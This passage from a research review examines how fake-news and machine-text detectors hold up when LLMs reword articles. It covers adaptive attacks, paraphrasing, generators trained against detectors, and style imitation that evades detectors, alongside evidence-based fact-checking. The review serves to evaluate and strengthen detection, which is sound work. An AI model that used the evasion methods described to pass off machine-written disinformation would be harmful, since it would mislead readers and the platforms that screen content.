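SheepDog caught 96.5 percent of the neutralised false stories and accepted only 7.3 percent of the neutralised true ones, about 57 of 792. These two figures average to the 51.9 percent accuracy that the paper prints, so that number isn't a simple misprint. Other rows of the same table are inconsistent. For DeBERTa on PolitiFact, the table gives 100 percent precision for both classes, which would mean it made no mistakes, but an accuracy of 70 percent.

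Much of the conflict comes from which articles each test made neutral. Tahmasebi and colleagues neutralised both true and false stories. The emotion test in *MANTIS* made false stories neutral and true stories more intense, so it included no neutral true stories. Even if SheepDog caught every false story in that test, it must have labelled at least 52 percent of the intense true stories as true to reach 76.2 percent accuracy. If SheepDog tends to label neutral celebrity news as fake, that bias would make it fail badly on the first test but help it catch the false stories on the second.

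The same tendency is weaker on PolitiFact. Neutralising the articles' tone raised the share of false stories that SheepDog caught from 88 to 98 percent, but lowered the share of true stories it accepted from 91 to 69 percent. Untrained Llama did the opposite, labelling more stories as true when the tone was neutral.

This doesn't explain why SheepDog has the tendency at all, since its training included sober copies of both true and false stories, and a loss that penalised it for classifying the copies differently. The rewriter may matter, because GPT-3.5 wrote SheepDog's sober copies and another model's neutral prose may differ from them in ways that affect the detector. The cut-off may also be badly placed. If neutralising raised every article's fakeness score by a similar amount, SheepDog could still rank false stories above true ones while classifying nearly all of them as fake. An AUROC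 would settle that, but Tahmasebi and colleagues give only scores that depend on the cut-off. The most direct test would be to give one trained copy of SheepDog both groups' neutral versions of the same true stories.

AdSent's own GossipCop figures contain a smaller discrepancy. It accepted 88.6 percent of true stories and caught 72.3 percent of false ones, which gives an accuracy of 80.4 percent on equal classes, but the paper reports 79.41 percent, with a macro-F1 of 78.33. *MANTIS* reports the same accuracy and macro-F1 for AdSent on the original articles. It describes its AdSent results as a fresh run, but the exact match on both numbers suggests that it copied them. AdSent's loss of four or five points under rewriting on GossipCop is therefore less certain than it looks.

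### New collections and a new language

A detector in use will have to classify news unlike the articles it was trained on. Tahmasebi and colleagues trained SheepDog on PolitiFact and tested it on LUN, which is also largely political. It scored 66.3 on the unaltered articles and 59.7 on neutralised ones. It had scored 93.0 when trained on LUN itself. AdSent did better than SheepDog in this test, but its score also fell when the articles were neutralised.

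The move to Chinese is harder still. *MANTIS* tested its own detector and AdSent, both trained on English celebrity news, on 1,350 posts from Weibo21. The table compares them with two LLMs that had no training for the task. The last column shows the share classified correctly throughout, calculated as before.

| Detector | Original | Style | Emotion | Framing | Union rate | Right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
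| *MANTIS* | 61.1 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 18.8% | 50% |
| AdSent | 58.0 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 29.4% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 66.3 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 62.6% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 76.9 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 55.5 | 53.1% | 36% |

Some robustness carried over from English to Chinese. The *MANTIS* detector changed its verdicts far less often than the Llama model it was built from. But it was five points worse than that model on the original posts, so training on English gossip had reduced its ability to judge Chinese news. Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training, was 16 points better on the originals and three points better on the emotional rewrites.

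Qwen would make fewer mistakes than either robust detector on a platform where most posts are undisguised. The choice is less clear where many posts are disguised, and a detector that gets half the posts right in every version isn't much use.

### Whether the rewrites keep the facts

The groups used quite different methods to check that their rewrites kept the facts.

| Rewrites | Who checked | Sample | Facts or claims kept |
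|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher-style attacks (Wu group) | No check reported | – | – |
| Sober training copies (Wu group) | GPT-3.5 | GossipCop and LUN | 86–89% |
| Positive, negative and neutral versions (Tahmasebi group) | One expert | 10 of each | 70–100% |
| Style, emotion and framing (*MANTIS*) | Two annotators | 60 pairs, half of them Chinese | 97% |
| Planted cues (Wan group) | Three annotators | – | 91% |

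Wu and colleagues checked the copies used to train SheepDog with the same model that had written them. The attack sets, which three later papers reused, have no such check. AdStyle's search for difficult styles used an LLM to judge whether the meaning had stayed the same.

Tahmasebi and colleagues report no changed facts in neutral rewrites, but their sample was only ten articles. Even if 26 percent of all the neutral rewrites had changed a fact, a random sample of ten would include none of those about one time in twenty. Three of the ten negative rewrites did change facts, which matters more because one of the attacks made true stories negative. At that rate, about 15 percent of the test set would be articles labeled true that no longer matched their sources. SheepDog lost 11.5 points on PolitiFact and 6.4 on GossipCop under this attack. Changed facts probably don't explain much of that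 loss, since a detector that sees only the text would rarely notice an altered quotation, but the labels aren't reliable enough to rule it out.

The check in *MANTIS* was better, and the instructions to its rewriter were much stricter about names, numbers, negations and quotations. Two of the 60 rewrites still changed a claim. The union rate gives an attacker three rewrites per article, so if errors were independent, the share of articles with at least one changed claim would be

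1 − (58/60)³ = 9.7%.

That is higher than the finished detector's union rates of 7.5 and 5.1 percent. Once a detector is this good, some of its remaining "failures" may be correct responses to a changed claim, so further improvement on the benchmark will be hard to interpret. Finding out would require reading the rewrites that changed a verdict, because a random sample of rewrites isn't enough. This would be quick for PolitiFact, which has only about six such articles.

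### True stories that no forger would disguise

The publisher-style attack, the positive-and-negative attack and the *MANTIS* tests all disguise false stories and also rewrite true ones to look dubious, so half of each score does not measure how well the disguise works.

The style of the true stories can greatly affect detection scores. When the false stories were all in CNN's style, switching the true ones from the *National Enquirer*'s style to *The Sun*'s raised LLaMA2-13B's PolitiFact score from 33.2 to 53.6 and GPT-3.5's from 42.1 to 56.6. Singh and colleagues found the same ordering on all three collections when they reused these sets with newer models.

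SheepDog's scores on the same two sets were 81.0 and 82.4. On LUN, the gap was 2.3 points for SheepDog and 15.8 for plain RoBERTa. Much of the benefit of SheepDog's training may therefore have come from stopping the detector from rejecting true stories written in one tabloid's style.

Tahmasebi and colleagues give separate results for true and false stories, which makes it possible to count what happened to AdSent on PolitiFact. (Their text describes the make-up of the sets differently, but the counts fit the arrangement in the original paper. One printed recall doesn't match its accuracy, so the table relies on the accuracy.)

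| Version | True stories accepted (of 45) | False stories caught (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43 | 38 |
| True as *National Enquirer* | 35 | – |
| True as *The Sun* | 37 | – |
| False as CNN | – | 42 |
| False as *New York Times* | – | 41 |

AdSent caught more of the false stories after an LLM had disguised them as mainstream news. Its score fell under the attack, from 89.9 to as low as 84.4, only because it rejected true stories when they imitated a tabloid. These results suggest that the detector wasn't vulnerable to forgers using this disguise, although the score of 84.4 alone makes it look somewhat vulnerable.

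When deciding whether to use a detector, it helps to know what share of disguised false stories it catches and what share of ordinary true stories it flags. On PolitiFact, AdSent catches 91 to 93 percent of disguised false stories and flags 4 percent of ordinary true ones. *MANTIS* reports only scores that combine the two classes, so we can't calculate these shares for its detector.

### What ninety articles can show

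For a detector that gets 90 percent of PolitiFact's 90 test articles right, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 90) = 0.062,

or 6 points either way. Comparing two detectors on the same articles is a little easier, because only the articles on which they disagree matter. Suppose one detector is right on k articles that the other gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. If the two were equally good, a result that one-sided would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. That is 6 percent for five articles and 3 percent for six. So a lead of fewer than six articles on PolitiFact can't pass the usual 5 percent test, and a larger one passes only if most of the disagreements go the same way.

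| Claimed gain | Size | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| SheepDog over RoBERTa, PolitiFact, first publisher attack | About 4 of 90 articles | No |
| SheepDog over RoBERTa, GossipCop, same attack | About 55 of 1,584 | Probably |
| SheepDog over RoBERTa, LUN, same attack | About 500 of 1,500 | Yes |
| AdSent over SheepDog, PolitiFact, publisher styles | 4 to 5 of 90 | No |
| *MANTIS* over AdSent, any PolitiFact test | At most about 3 of 90 | No |
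| *MANTIS* over SheepDog, PolitiFact, framing | 12 of 90 | Probably |
| *MANTIS* over SheepDog, GossipCop, union rate | 63 verdicts overturned against 104 | Yes |

Wu and colleagues report that SheepDog's lead on PolitiFact is statistically significant, based on an average of ten training runs. Averaging removes the luck of a particular run, but every run used the same 90 articles, so the result may still depend on which articles were chosen. SheepDog's lead on all four publisher-style sets adds little evidence, because the sets are rewrites of the same stories. Singh and colleagues therefore calculate their margins from 90 articles instead of 360.

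The attacks lower accuracy by much more than the margins of error. In Singh and colleagues' results, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on PolitiFact fell from 74 percent (margin of error 65 to 82) to 33 percent (25 to 44) under the strongest attack. We can be confident that rewriting harms undefended LLMs and that SheepDog's training helps on LUN, but the ranking of the best defences on PolitiFact is mostly noise.

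### An attacker who tries again

The rewrites discussed so far were fixed before anyone ran the detector. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the finished detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who may use any knowledge of it within the agreed rules. It also recommends scoring each image by whichever attack works best on it, which is the idea behind the union attack success rate.

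Taking the worst of several rewrites is better than averaging them, but it still can't tell us how bad things could get. Let V be the rewrites in a test and R all the rewrites that keep the article's claim. Since V is part of R,

max over v in V of ℓ(v, y) ≤ max over r in R of ℓ(r, y),

where ℓ is the detector's loss and y the correct label. A test measures the left side, and an attacker cares about the right. Adding more rewrites to the test can raise the left side, but no finite list shows how far it is from the right.

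Suppose a detector wrongly passes 5 percent of rewrites of a false story, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries three rewrites would have a 14 percent chance of getting at least one past the detector, and one who tries fifty would have a 92 percent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and some stories may never pass. But an attacker who learns from each verdict should do better than one who guesses.

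Research on image classifiers gives good reason to doubt that robustness results hold outside their developers' own tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the published defences they chose. The developers of nearly all those defences had already done some form of adaptive testing. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and for most of the defences they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already called tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard set of attacks succeeded 52 percent of the time, and an attack designed for the defence succeeded more than 85 percent.

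Text differs from images in ways that help the defender. An attacker can change an image by amounts too small to see and calculate which change will do the most damage. Words can't change by tiny amounts, and an altered news story has to remain readable and keep its false claim. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a fake-news classifier resisted attack better than classifiers of topic or sentiment. Robustness studies are still hard to compare because, as the paper also points out, almost all of them use their own dataset, classifier and attack.

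The closest evidence for news comes from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), which limited the attacker to 50 queries per text because platforms are thought to allow 10 to 100 posts a day. An LLM proposed rewordings, and the attacker used the classifier's responses to decide what to try next. Against a BERT classifier of hyperpartisan news, two versions of the method changed 18.5 and 30 percent of the verdicts. Older methods that replace single words changed between 0 and 11 percent, mainly because a news article is too long to search word by word in 50 attempts. Using a larger classifier did not reliably make the attacks less successful.

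These numbers don't transfer directly to SheepDog or its rivals. The classifiers had no special defence, and they judged whether an article was hyperpartisan, which depends on style more than truth does. The attacker also saw the classifier's numerical score, whereas a platform would normally show only whether a post got through. Przybyła and colleagues asked annotators to compare their rewrites with those of older methods. For news, in cases where annotators had a preference, they chose the new rewrites as better at keeping the meaning 75 percent of the time. The comparison shows an improvement but doesn't measure how many rewrites kept the meaning intact.

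None of the four papers on robust veracity detectors reports a full adaptive test. Park and colleagues came closest. In one of their attacks, an LLM judged an article, explained its verdict, and then rewrote the article to avoid that verdict. Their detector, AdStyle, had an AUROC of 0.946 under this attack, compared with 0.888 for the plain detector. But the attack adapted to the verdicts of a general-purpose LLM rather than AdStyle's. Another attack used a paraphrasing model trained adversarially on the dataset, but the paper doesn't say that it was trained against AdStyle.

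AdStyle would be easy to test properly because its training already searches for styles that confuse the current detector. Its developers could run that search once more after training ends and report the results without retraining. Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to attack the whole system, including any preprocessing, so a test of AdSent should look for rewrites that still mislead the detector after they are neutralised. AdSent may be vulnerable to such rewrites, since on PolitiFact it scored lower on the framing rewrites in *MANTIS* than on the style or emotion rewrites. *MANTIS* itself should be tested on rewrites outside its six kinds, because Tramèr and colleagues found that training against a weak attack often leaves a model open to a stronger one.

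A useful test would start only from false stories that the detector catches, allow a stated number of queries, and have people check the claim in every rewrite that gets through. The resulting curve would show the share of false stories that pass after 1, 10 or 50 attempts. A platform could then decide how many attempts to allow before blocking an account, a defence that none of these detectors provides by itself.

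## Whether machine-text detection survives disguise

Most of the evidence that software can recognise machine-written news comes from text that nobody had tried to disguise. A writer can disguise it by paraphrasing it, changing individual characters, imitating a human writer's style, or training the generator against a detector. Researchers agree that these methods can make detectors perform much worse, but disagree about whether the cause is flaws in particular detectors or a limit that applies to all of them.

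### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that a limit exists. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Take any set of texts, such as all articles that use the word "crucial" twice, and compare the chance that a machine's text falls in the set with the chance that a person's text does. TV is the largest difference that any set can produce:

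TV = max over sets A of [P(machine text is in A) − P(human text is in A)].

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine writes a text in the set and the probability that a person does. TV is 0 if people and machines write every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same text. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so the share of machine text it catches can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1 percent of human articles can catch at most 21 percent of machine-written ones.

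Averaging this limit over every possible false positive rate gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.2, the highest AUROC any detector could reach is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even a detector that reached this limit would put nearly a third of human–machine pairs in the wrong order.

The theorem doesn't give the size of TV in practice, but a detector's results set a minimum. In the tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught at least 97.3 percent of the machine-written ones. Apart from sampling error, TV was therefore at least 0.97 for those passages, so the theorem did not rule out accurate detection. Sadasivan and colleagues are more concerned about better LLMs, and about adversaries who train one to write like a particular group of people. They present some evidence that TV falls as models improve, though they concede that it is hard to estimate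 from a finite set of texts.

They also tested how paraphrasing affects existing detectors, using news passages of about 300 tokens written by older, freely available LLMs. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC of DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector that compares a text with altered copies, from 0.965 to 0.252. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a large RoBERTa detector from OpenAI caught every machine-written passage before paraphrasing and 60 percent afterwards.

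The texts were still distinguishable at an AUROC of 0.252, since indistinguishable texts would have given 0.5. DetectGPT usually ranked the paraphrases as more human than the human articles, so reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.748. By the formula above, that is possible only if TV was at least 0.29. But reversing the scores would ruin the detector on ordinary machine text, and a defender doesn't know which articles are paraphrases.

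Paraphrasing can also damage the article's claims, which the adversary has to keep. When Sadasivan and colleagues asked people to rate how well repeated paraphrases kept the content, 70 percent of the ratings for one paraphraser and 83 percent for another were 4 or 5 out of 5. They point out that damage matters less in a social media post than in a news article.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied within weeks in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the inequality but applied it to a batch of texts instead of one. If all n texts come independently from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between a human batch and a machine batch grows with n and approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so if that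 distance is halved, a detector needs about four times as many texts.

Suppose the only difference between human and machine articles is a habit of wording that appears in 60 percent of machine articles and 40 percent of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2 for one article. For a batch of articles from one source, the best detector counts those with the habit and labels the source a machine if they are in the majority.

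| Articles from the source | Share of sources judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

The two results are compatible because one concerns a single text and the other a collection. Length helps for much the same reason, since a long article gives a detector more words to examine. According to the reply, as summarised in the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), the claim of impossibility was too pessimistic because it ignored both the number of texts and their length.

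If an LLM imitated human writing perfectly, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text would be zero, and examining more texts wouldn't help detection. The simple version of the reply also assumes that a source's texts are all human-written or all machine-written, which isn't true of many news sites.

### Three benchmarks and their predecessor

We can't work out from theory how much disguise hurts existing detectors. RAID, a benchmark from 2024, made it standard to test this. It has more than 6 million English texts by 11 LLMs, covering eight kinds of writing, including news, and 11 kinds of manipulation. Its LLMs, which range from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4, are now old.

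Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built SheepDog, extended this approach to eight languages in *DetectRL-X*. Their 3.46 million texts cover six kinds of writing, again including news, and come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. They tested 12 detectors against four kinds of paraphrasing and four kinds of character change. The table shows macro-F1 for five of the detectors. For the last column, the researchers set the cut-off to flag 1 percent of human text.

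| Detector | Undisguised | Characters changed | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, 1% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | over 99.9 | 97.9 | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| mDeBERTa (fine-tuned) | over 99.9 | 98.3 | 73.4 | 63.9 |
| Biscope (trained) | 92.9 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 37.6 |
| GECScore (statistical) | 83.2 | 31.0 | 38.0 | 33.6 |
| Binoculars (statistical) | 75.9 | 45.6 | 53.5 | 41.1 |

Paraphrasing hurt the two best detectors by far the most, while character changes lowered their scores by about 2 points. The paper reports that character changes lowered trained detectors' scores by 13 points on average, but nearly all of that loss comes from Biscope. Character changes therefore seem manageable for a well-trained classifier, unlike paraphrasing.

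The last column matters most to an editor, who can't accuse many innocent writers. If the false positive rate stayed at 1 percent on the test texts, a score of 64 means the classifier caught only a little over a third of the paraphrased machine text. GECScore's 33.6 is about what a detector would get by flagging nothing. All these scores pool news with other writing, such as novels and marketing copy, so the loss on news alone could be larger or smaller.

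The benchmark also has a third category, human writing that an LLM has polished, expanded or condensed. mDeBERTa separated the three categories with a macro-F1 of 96.8 on kinds of text included in its training set and 79.2 on kinds that were not. Many journalists use an LLM this way without meaning to hide anything, and the two-way scores understate how hard it is to tell their work from disguised machine text.

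In *MAGA-Bench*, Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make LLMs write more like people from the start, instead of disguising finished text. Their methods ranged from role-playing to training the generator against a detector. The 936,000 texts are in English and Chinese and cover 20 kinds of writing, including two collections of news. The benchmark leaves out paraphrased text, so it complements the others.

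Generating more human-like text lowered the average AUROC of 12 detectors from 0.714 to 0.633, but the size of the drop varied widely. Binoculars fell from 0.868 to 0.797, while Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, fell only from 0.840 to 0.834, and DETree, a trained detector, only from 0.939 to 0.929. Several of the detectors that lost the most were already close to chance. No single method lowered the average by more than about 5 points, and training the generator against a detector lowered it by 3.5.

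AUROC isn't enough for choosing a detector. DETree had the best AUROC in the test, but at its default cut-off it flagged 84 percent of the human texts as machine-written. A newsroom that used it without adjusting the cut-off would wrongly flag most of its own writers' work. When the cut-off was adjusted to flag only 5 percent of human texts, DETree was 87 percent accurate on the plain texts and 85 percent accurate on the human-like ones.

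The human-like texts also improved detection when used as training data. Song and colleagues trained one copy of RoBERTa on plain machine text and another on the human-like texts, then tested both on four outside collections. The first copy had an average AUROC of 0.829 and the second 0.875. The gain is worthwhile, though Binoculars scored 0.856 on the same collections with no training.

*MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing platform with 26 detectors and 12 kinds of text manipulation. Its published results cover only undisguised text, so they don't show how much any disguise reduces detection. The test set is also small, with about 100 human and 100 machine-written texts. The paper reports how much machine text each detector catches at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, but with 100 human texts, that rate can only mean no false positives in the sample.

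The platform's testing rules are better than its first results. It manipulates only the machine text and keeps the cut-off chosen before the manipulation. A defender has to set the cut-off this way because nobody knows in advance which disguise an article will have. Studies that choose the best cut-off after seeing the disguised texts make detectors look stronger than they would be in use.

None of the three 2026 benchmarks tests Pangram, OriginalityAI or GPTZero, so these results can't show how well the commercial detectors cope with disguise.

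### Whether new detectors trained on the test's disguises

Two detectors from June 2026 are claimed to be highly robust to disguise. *WaveDetect* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats a text as a signal. A small language model gives each word a probability, and a wavelet transform, which finds patterns at several scales, turns the sequence of probabilities into a kind of image. A neural network then classifies the image as human or machine. The idea is that word probabilities vary more smoothly in machine text than in human text, and that this pattern survives rewording.

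The main result is an AUROC of 0.979 on RAID for Liu and colleagues' detector, against 0.841 for Binoculars. But the detector's training set contained the same 11 kinds of manipulation as the test set, though none of the test prompts. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the manipulations, so the two can be compared.

| Detector | RAID: AUROC | RAID: machine text caught at 0.1% false positives | GPT-4o text: AUROC | Medical and legal text: AUROC |
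|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveDetect, trained on disguised text | 0.979 | 54.7% | 0.815 | 0.956 |
| WaveDetect, trained without it | 0.836 | 7.8% | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| Binoculars | 0.841 | 35.8% | 0.836 | 0.923 |

Without training on disguised text, WaveDetect did slightly worse than Binoculars on RAID and caught far less machine-written text at the strict cut-off, though the paper describes this version as better overall than the older detectors. The smaller training set also left out some ways of generating text, so the missing disguises may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results give little reason to attribute the robustness to the wavelets, since most of it appeared only when the detector had trained on the same disguises used in the test.

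Training on disguised text had mixed effects on other kinds of text. It helped considerably on medical and legal writing, which neither version of the detector had trained on, but it lowered AUROC by about 4 points on text by GPT-4o, a newer model than any in RAID. Liu and colleagues think the disguised examples made it harder for the detector to tell human from machine writing.

*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that most disguises change a text's wording much more than its content. An LLM writes two more versions of each text, one that keeps the content but simplifies the wording, and one that keeps the manner of expression but changes the content. An existing detector scores all three versions, and a simple statistical model decides whether the scores together look more like those of human or machine writing.

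With Fast-DetectGPT as the scorer, Triospect raised AUROC on disguised texts from 0.627 to 0.850. These texts had been edited by people, run through commercial tools sold to disguise machine text, or rewritten by an LLM. On RAID's news articles, AUROC rose from 0.761 to 0.878. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, though, Triospect caught only 44 percent of the disguised texts, up from 31 percent.

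The commercial tools were the main threat to detection. Fast-DetectGPT recognised most texts that human editors had reworked, even though the editors had changed more than half of each one. This is somewhat reassuring about an adversary who edits machine text by hand, but the result rests on 250 texts and five editors, none of them a native English speaker.

Bao and colleagues fitted Triospect on half of a collection and tested it on the other half, so its examples also included the test's disguises. The overlap is less worrying here because the model has only a few parameters to fit and reached its full score with 20 pairs of human and machine texts, which gave it little opportunity to memorise particular disguises. Leaving a source LLM, a subject area or a language out of the examples barely changed the results. Leaving out one kind of disguise would be the most direct test of whether its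 robustness extends to new kinds.

Two of the paper's other results limit the claim. On disguised texts, Raidar, an older detector that also relies on rewriting, had a higher AUROC than Triospect, at 0.911, though it did much worse on RAID. When the disguise only swapped in synonyms, Triospect made 118 errors, compared with 108 for Binoculars alone. Nineteen of Triospect's errors were human texts wrongly flagged, while Binoculars flagged none.

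### Style as a fingerprint

Style may be the hardest evidence of machine origin to remove. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (ICML 2026), Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews tested StyleDetect, a detector that uses a neural network trained to give similar numbers to texts by the same author, whatever their subject. StyleDetect compares a new text with 100 samples of machine writing and flags it if the styles are close.

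The table gives AUROC on Reddit comments. The two rows without disguise differ because the researchers used different LLMs for the two groups of tests.

| Disguise | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Generator trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Generator trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
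| Paraphrasing by a general-purpose LLM | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrasing by a specialised model | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Style imitation by a small specialised model | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Training the generator against Fast-DetectGPT also defeated Binoculars, which relies on similar word probabilities, but it hardly affected StyleDetect. Even training against StyleDetect lowered its score by only a point. The disguise that hurt StyleDetect most made the text easier for the other two detectors to recognise. An adversary using any of these methods would therefore do badly against a defender running both kinds of detector.

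StyleDetect had an advantage because its 100 samples were undisguised text from the same LLMs whose text it was judging. To check how much this mattered, the researchers gave the same samples to a detector that compared meaning instead of style. Its average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.95 for StyleDetect, so the samples alone don't explain the result.

Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that the known disguises fail because each person writes differently, so there is no general human style to imitate. A generator that has learned only to avoid looking like a machine doesn't end up writing like any particular person. They then built a stronger disguise by training a generator both to imitate individual human authors and to evade a detector. On single texts, it evaded all nine detectors they tried, including three based on style.

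Disguised machine text became detectable once Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged a detector's scores over many texts. On Reddit, text from a generator trained against Fast-DetectGPT became detectable with five comments, while the stronger disguise lasted up to about 50. On blogs, the stronger disguise became detectable with only five posts. The researchers attribute this to training the disguise on informal Reddit comments, which are quite unlike blog posts. News is more formal still, so this version would probably do poorly on it, but an adversary could train another version on news.

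Disguising a text takes 5.6 seconds, compared with about half a second for the simpler method. This delay is unlikely to stop anyone, because one graphics processor could still disguise 1,000 comment-length texts in a little over an hour and a half.

### Judging a site and judging an article

These results fit the theory well. A good disguise can make the total variation between human and machine writing small for one text, but small differences add up across many texts. A weak detector could therefore still identify a machine-written news site, even if it is unreliable on any single article.

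Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of human-written articles and, because of a good disguise, only 10 percent of machine-written ones. An analyst runs it on 100 articles from each of several sites and calls a site machine-written if the detector flags at least five. If the detector's errors are independent, this rule gives these results.

| What the site publishes | Expected flags per 100 articles | Chance that the rule calls it machine-written |
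|---|---|---|
| Human writing only | 1 | 0.3% |
| Disguised machine writing only | 10 | 98% |
| One machine-written article in ten | 1.9 | 4% |
| Human writing in a style the detector often mistakes | 5 | 56% |

The first two rows support judging sites. The third covers a newspaper that runs some machine-written articles among many human ones, as many American papers do. The rule almost never flags such a paper, and when it does, it can't identify which articles a machine wrote.

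The last row is the most worrying because if a site's human writers produce formulaic text, such as match reports or weather summaries, the detector may flag 5 percent of it instead of 1 percent. Collecting more articles reduces random error but makes this systematic error worse, since the extra flags accumulate just as they would for machine-written text. Before judging a site, an investigator should therefore run the detector on comparable sites known to be human-written, or on the site's own articles from before ChatGPT if it has any.

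Pooling also requires knowing which texts belong together. This is fairly easy for the French AI-generated sites, since each publishes a great deal and fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Investigators can pool by site even if an operator invents a new byline for every article. The campaign that OpenAI attributed to users in Iran is much harder to pool. Its roughly 100 articles appeared in at least 20 outlets, or about five per outlet on average, among many articles by other people. An editor at one of those outlets would have had too few to pool, but someone who had already linked the articles could have tested all 100 together.

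## Whether evidence from outside the text escapes the problem

Critics of style-based detection usually propose checking an article's claims against other sources, which helped the human judge in the test by Schuster and colleagues. Software can do this too, and rewording an article doesn't change what other sources report, but an attacker can write some of those sources.

### One false claim, step by step

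An evidence-based checker extracts an article's claims, searches for sources, compares the two and gives a verdict. Suppose a site publishes this invented report:

"St Anne's Hospital published its trial of cannabis oil on Tuesday. Doctors gave the oil to 120 cancer patients for six weeks. Tumours shrank in most of them. Families deserve this hope."

The first step is to find the claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written news answers, a model lists every statement that might be verifiable, and a filter then removes those that aren't. In our example, the filter would remove the sentence about hope because it is opinion. The checker then searches for evidence. *OpenFC* (2026) requires its checker to search the open web before judging, and sets a cut-off date for the evidence. Suppose the search finds the hospital's own summary of the trial.

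| Extracted claim | The hospital's summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital published the trial on Tuesday | Published on Tuesday | Supported |
| 120 patients took the oil for six weeks | 120 patients, six weeks | Supported |
| Tumours shrank in most patients | Nausea improved; tumours did not shrink | Refuted |

*OpenFC* also allows two other verdicts, "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

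If someone rewrote the report as "Miracle oil MELTS tumours", the checker would extract much the same claim and find the same summary. Wording can still affect which claim is extracted, though. If the article only hinted at a cure by describing patients planning holidays, the extractor might produce a claim about holidays, and the search would miss the trial. The result also depends on how the checker combines its verdicts. Two of the three claims above are true, so a checker that scored articles by their share of supported claims would rate this one fairly well. The subtlest MANYFAKE articles, which are true stories with small details changed, would score even higher.

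### How accurate the checkers are

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 LLMs on about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-level scale. Without sources, the standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46 percent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, so it was often finding a published verdict. The Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a source.

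When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. They conclude that models are limited more by missing information than by poor reasoning. But every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the answer. This approach is useful against old rumours that come back, but not against claims nobody has checked.

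*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gives more reason to worry about how models judge evidence. When evidence was easy to find, a single search retrieved all the reference evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and more elaborate searching didn't improve accuracy. Of the 62 errors on such claims, 56 occurred when the model had the complete evidence. In another test, the evidence was missing from the collection for 37 errors, the search failed to retrieve it for 28, and the model had it for only 20. Better searching would therefore help with only some claims.

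The LiveFact benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from the news of November 2025, covers breaking news, which DeVerna and colleagues didn't test. Models received the headlines and source names available three days before an event, on the day, and three days after. The correct answer was "ambiguous" whenever that evidence couldn't settle a claim. The table shows macro-F1 for five of the 18 models.

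| Model | Three days before | On the day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.7 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5 | 79.6 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 55.0 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.5 | 62.3 | 63.9 |

Three days before the event, 84 percent of the claims were ambiguous. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have been more accurate than any of the 18 models, but its macro-F1 would have been only 30. GPT-5.2 could therefore distinguish to some extent between claims the evidence settled and ambiguous ones, while Llama-3.3-70B barely could.

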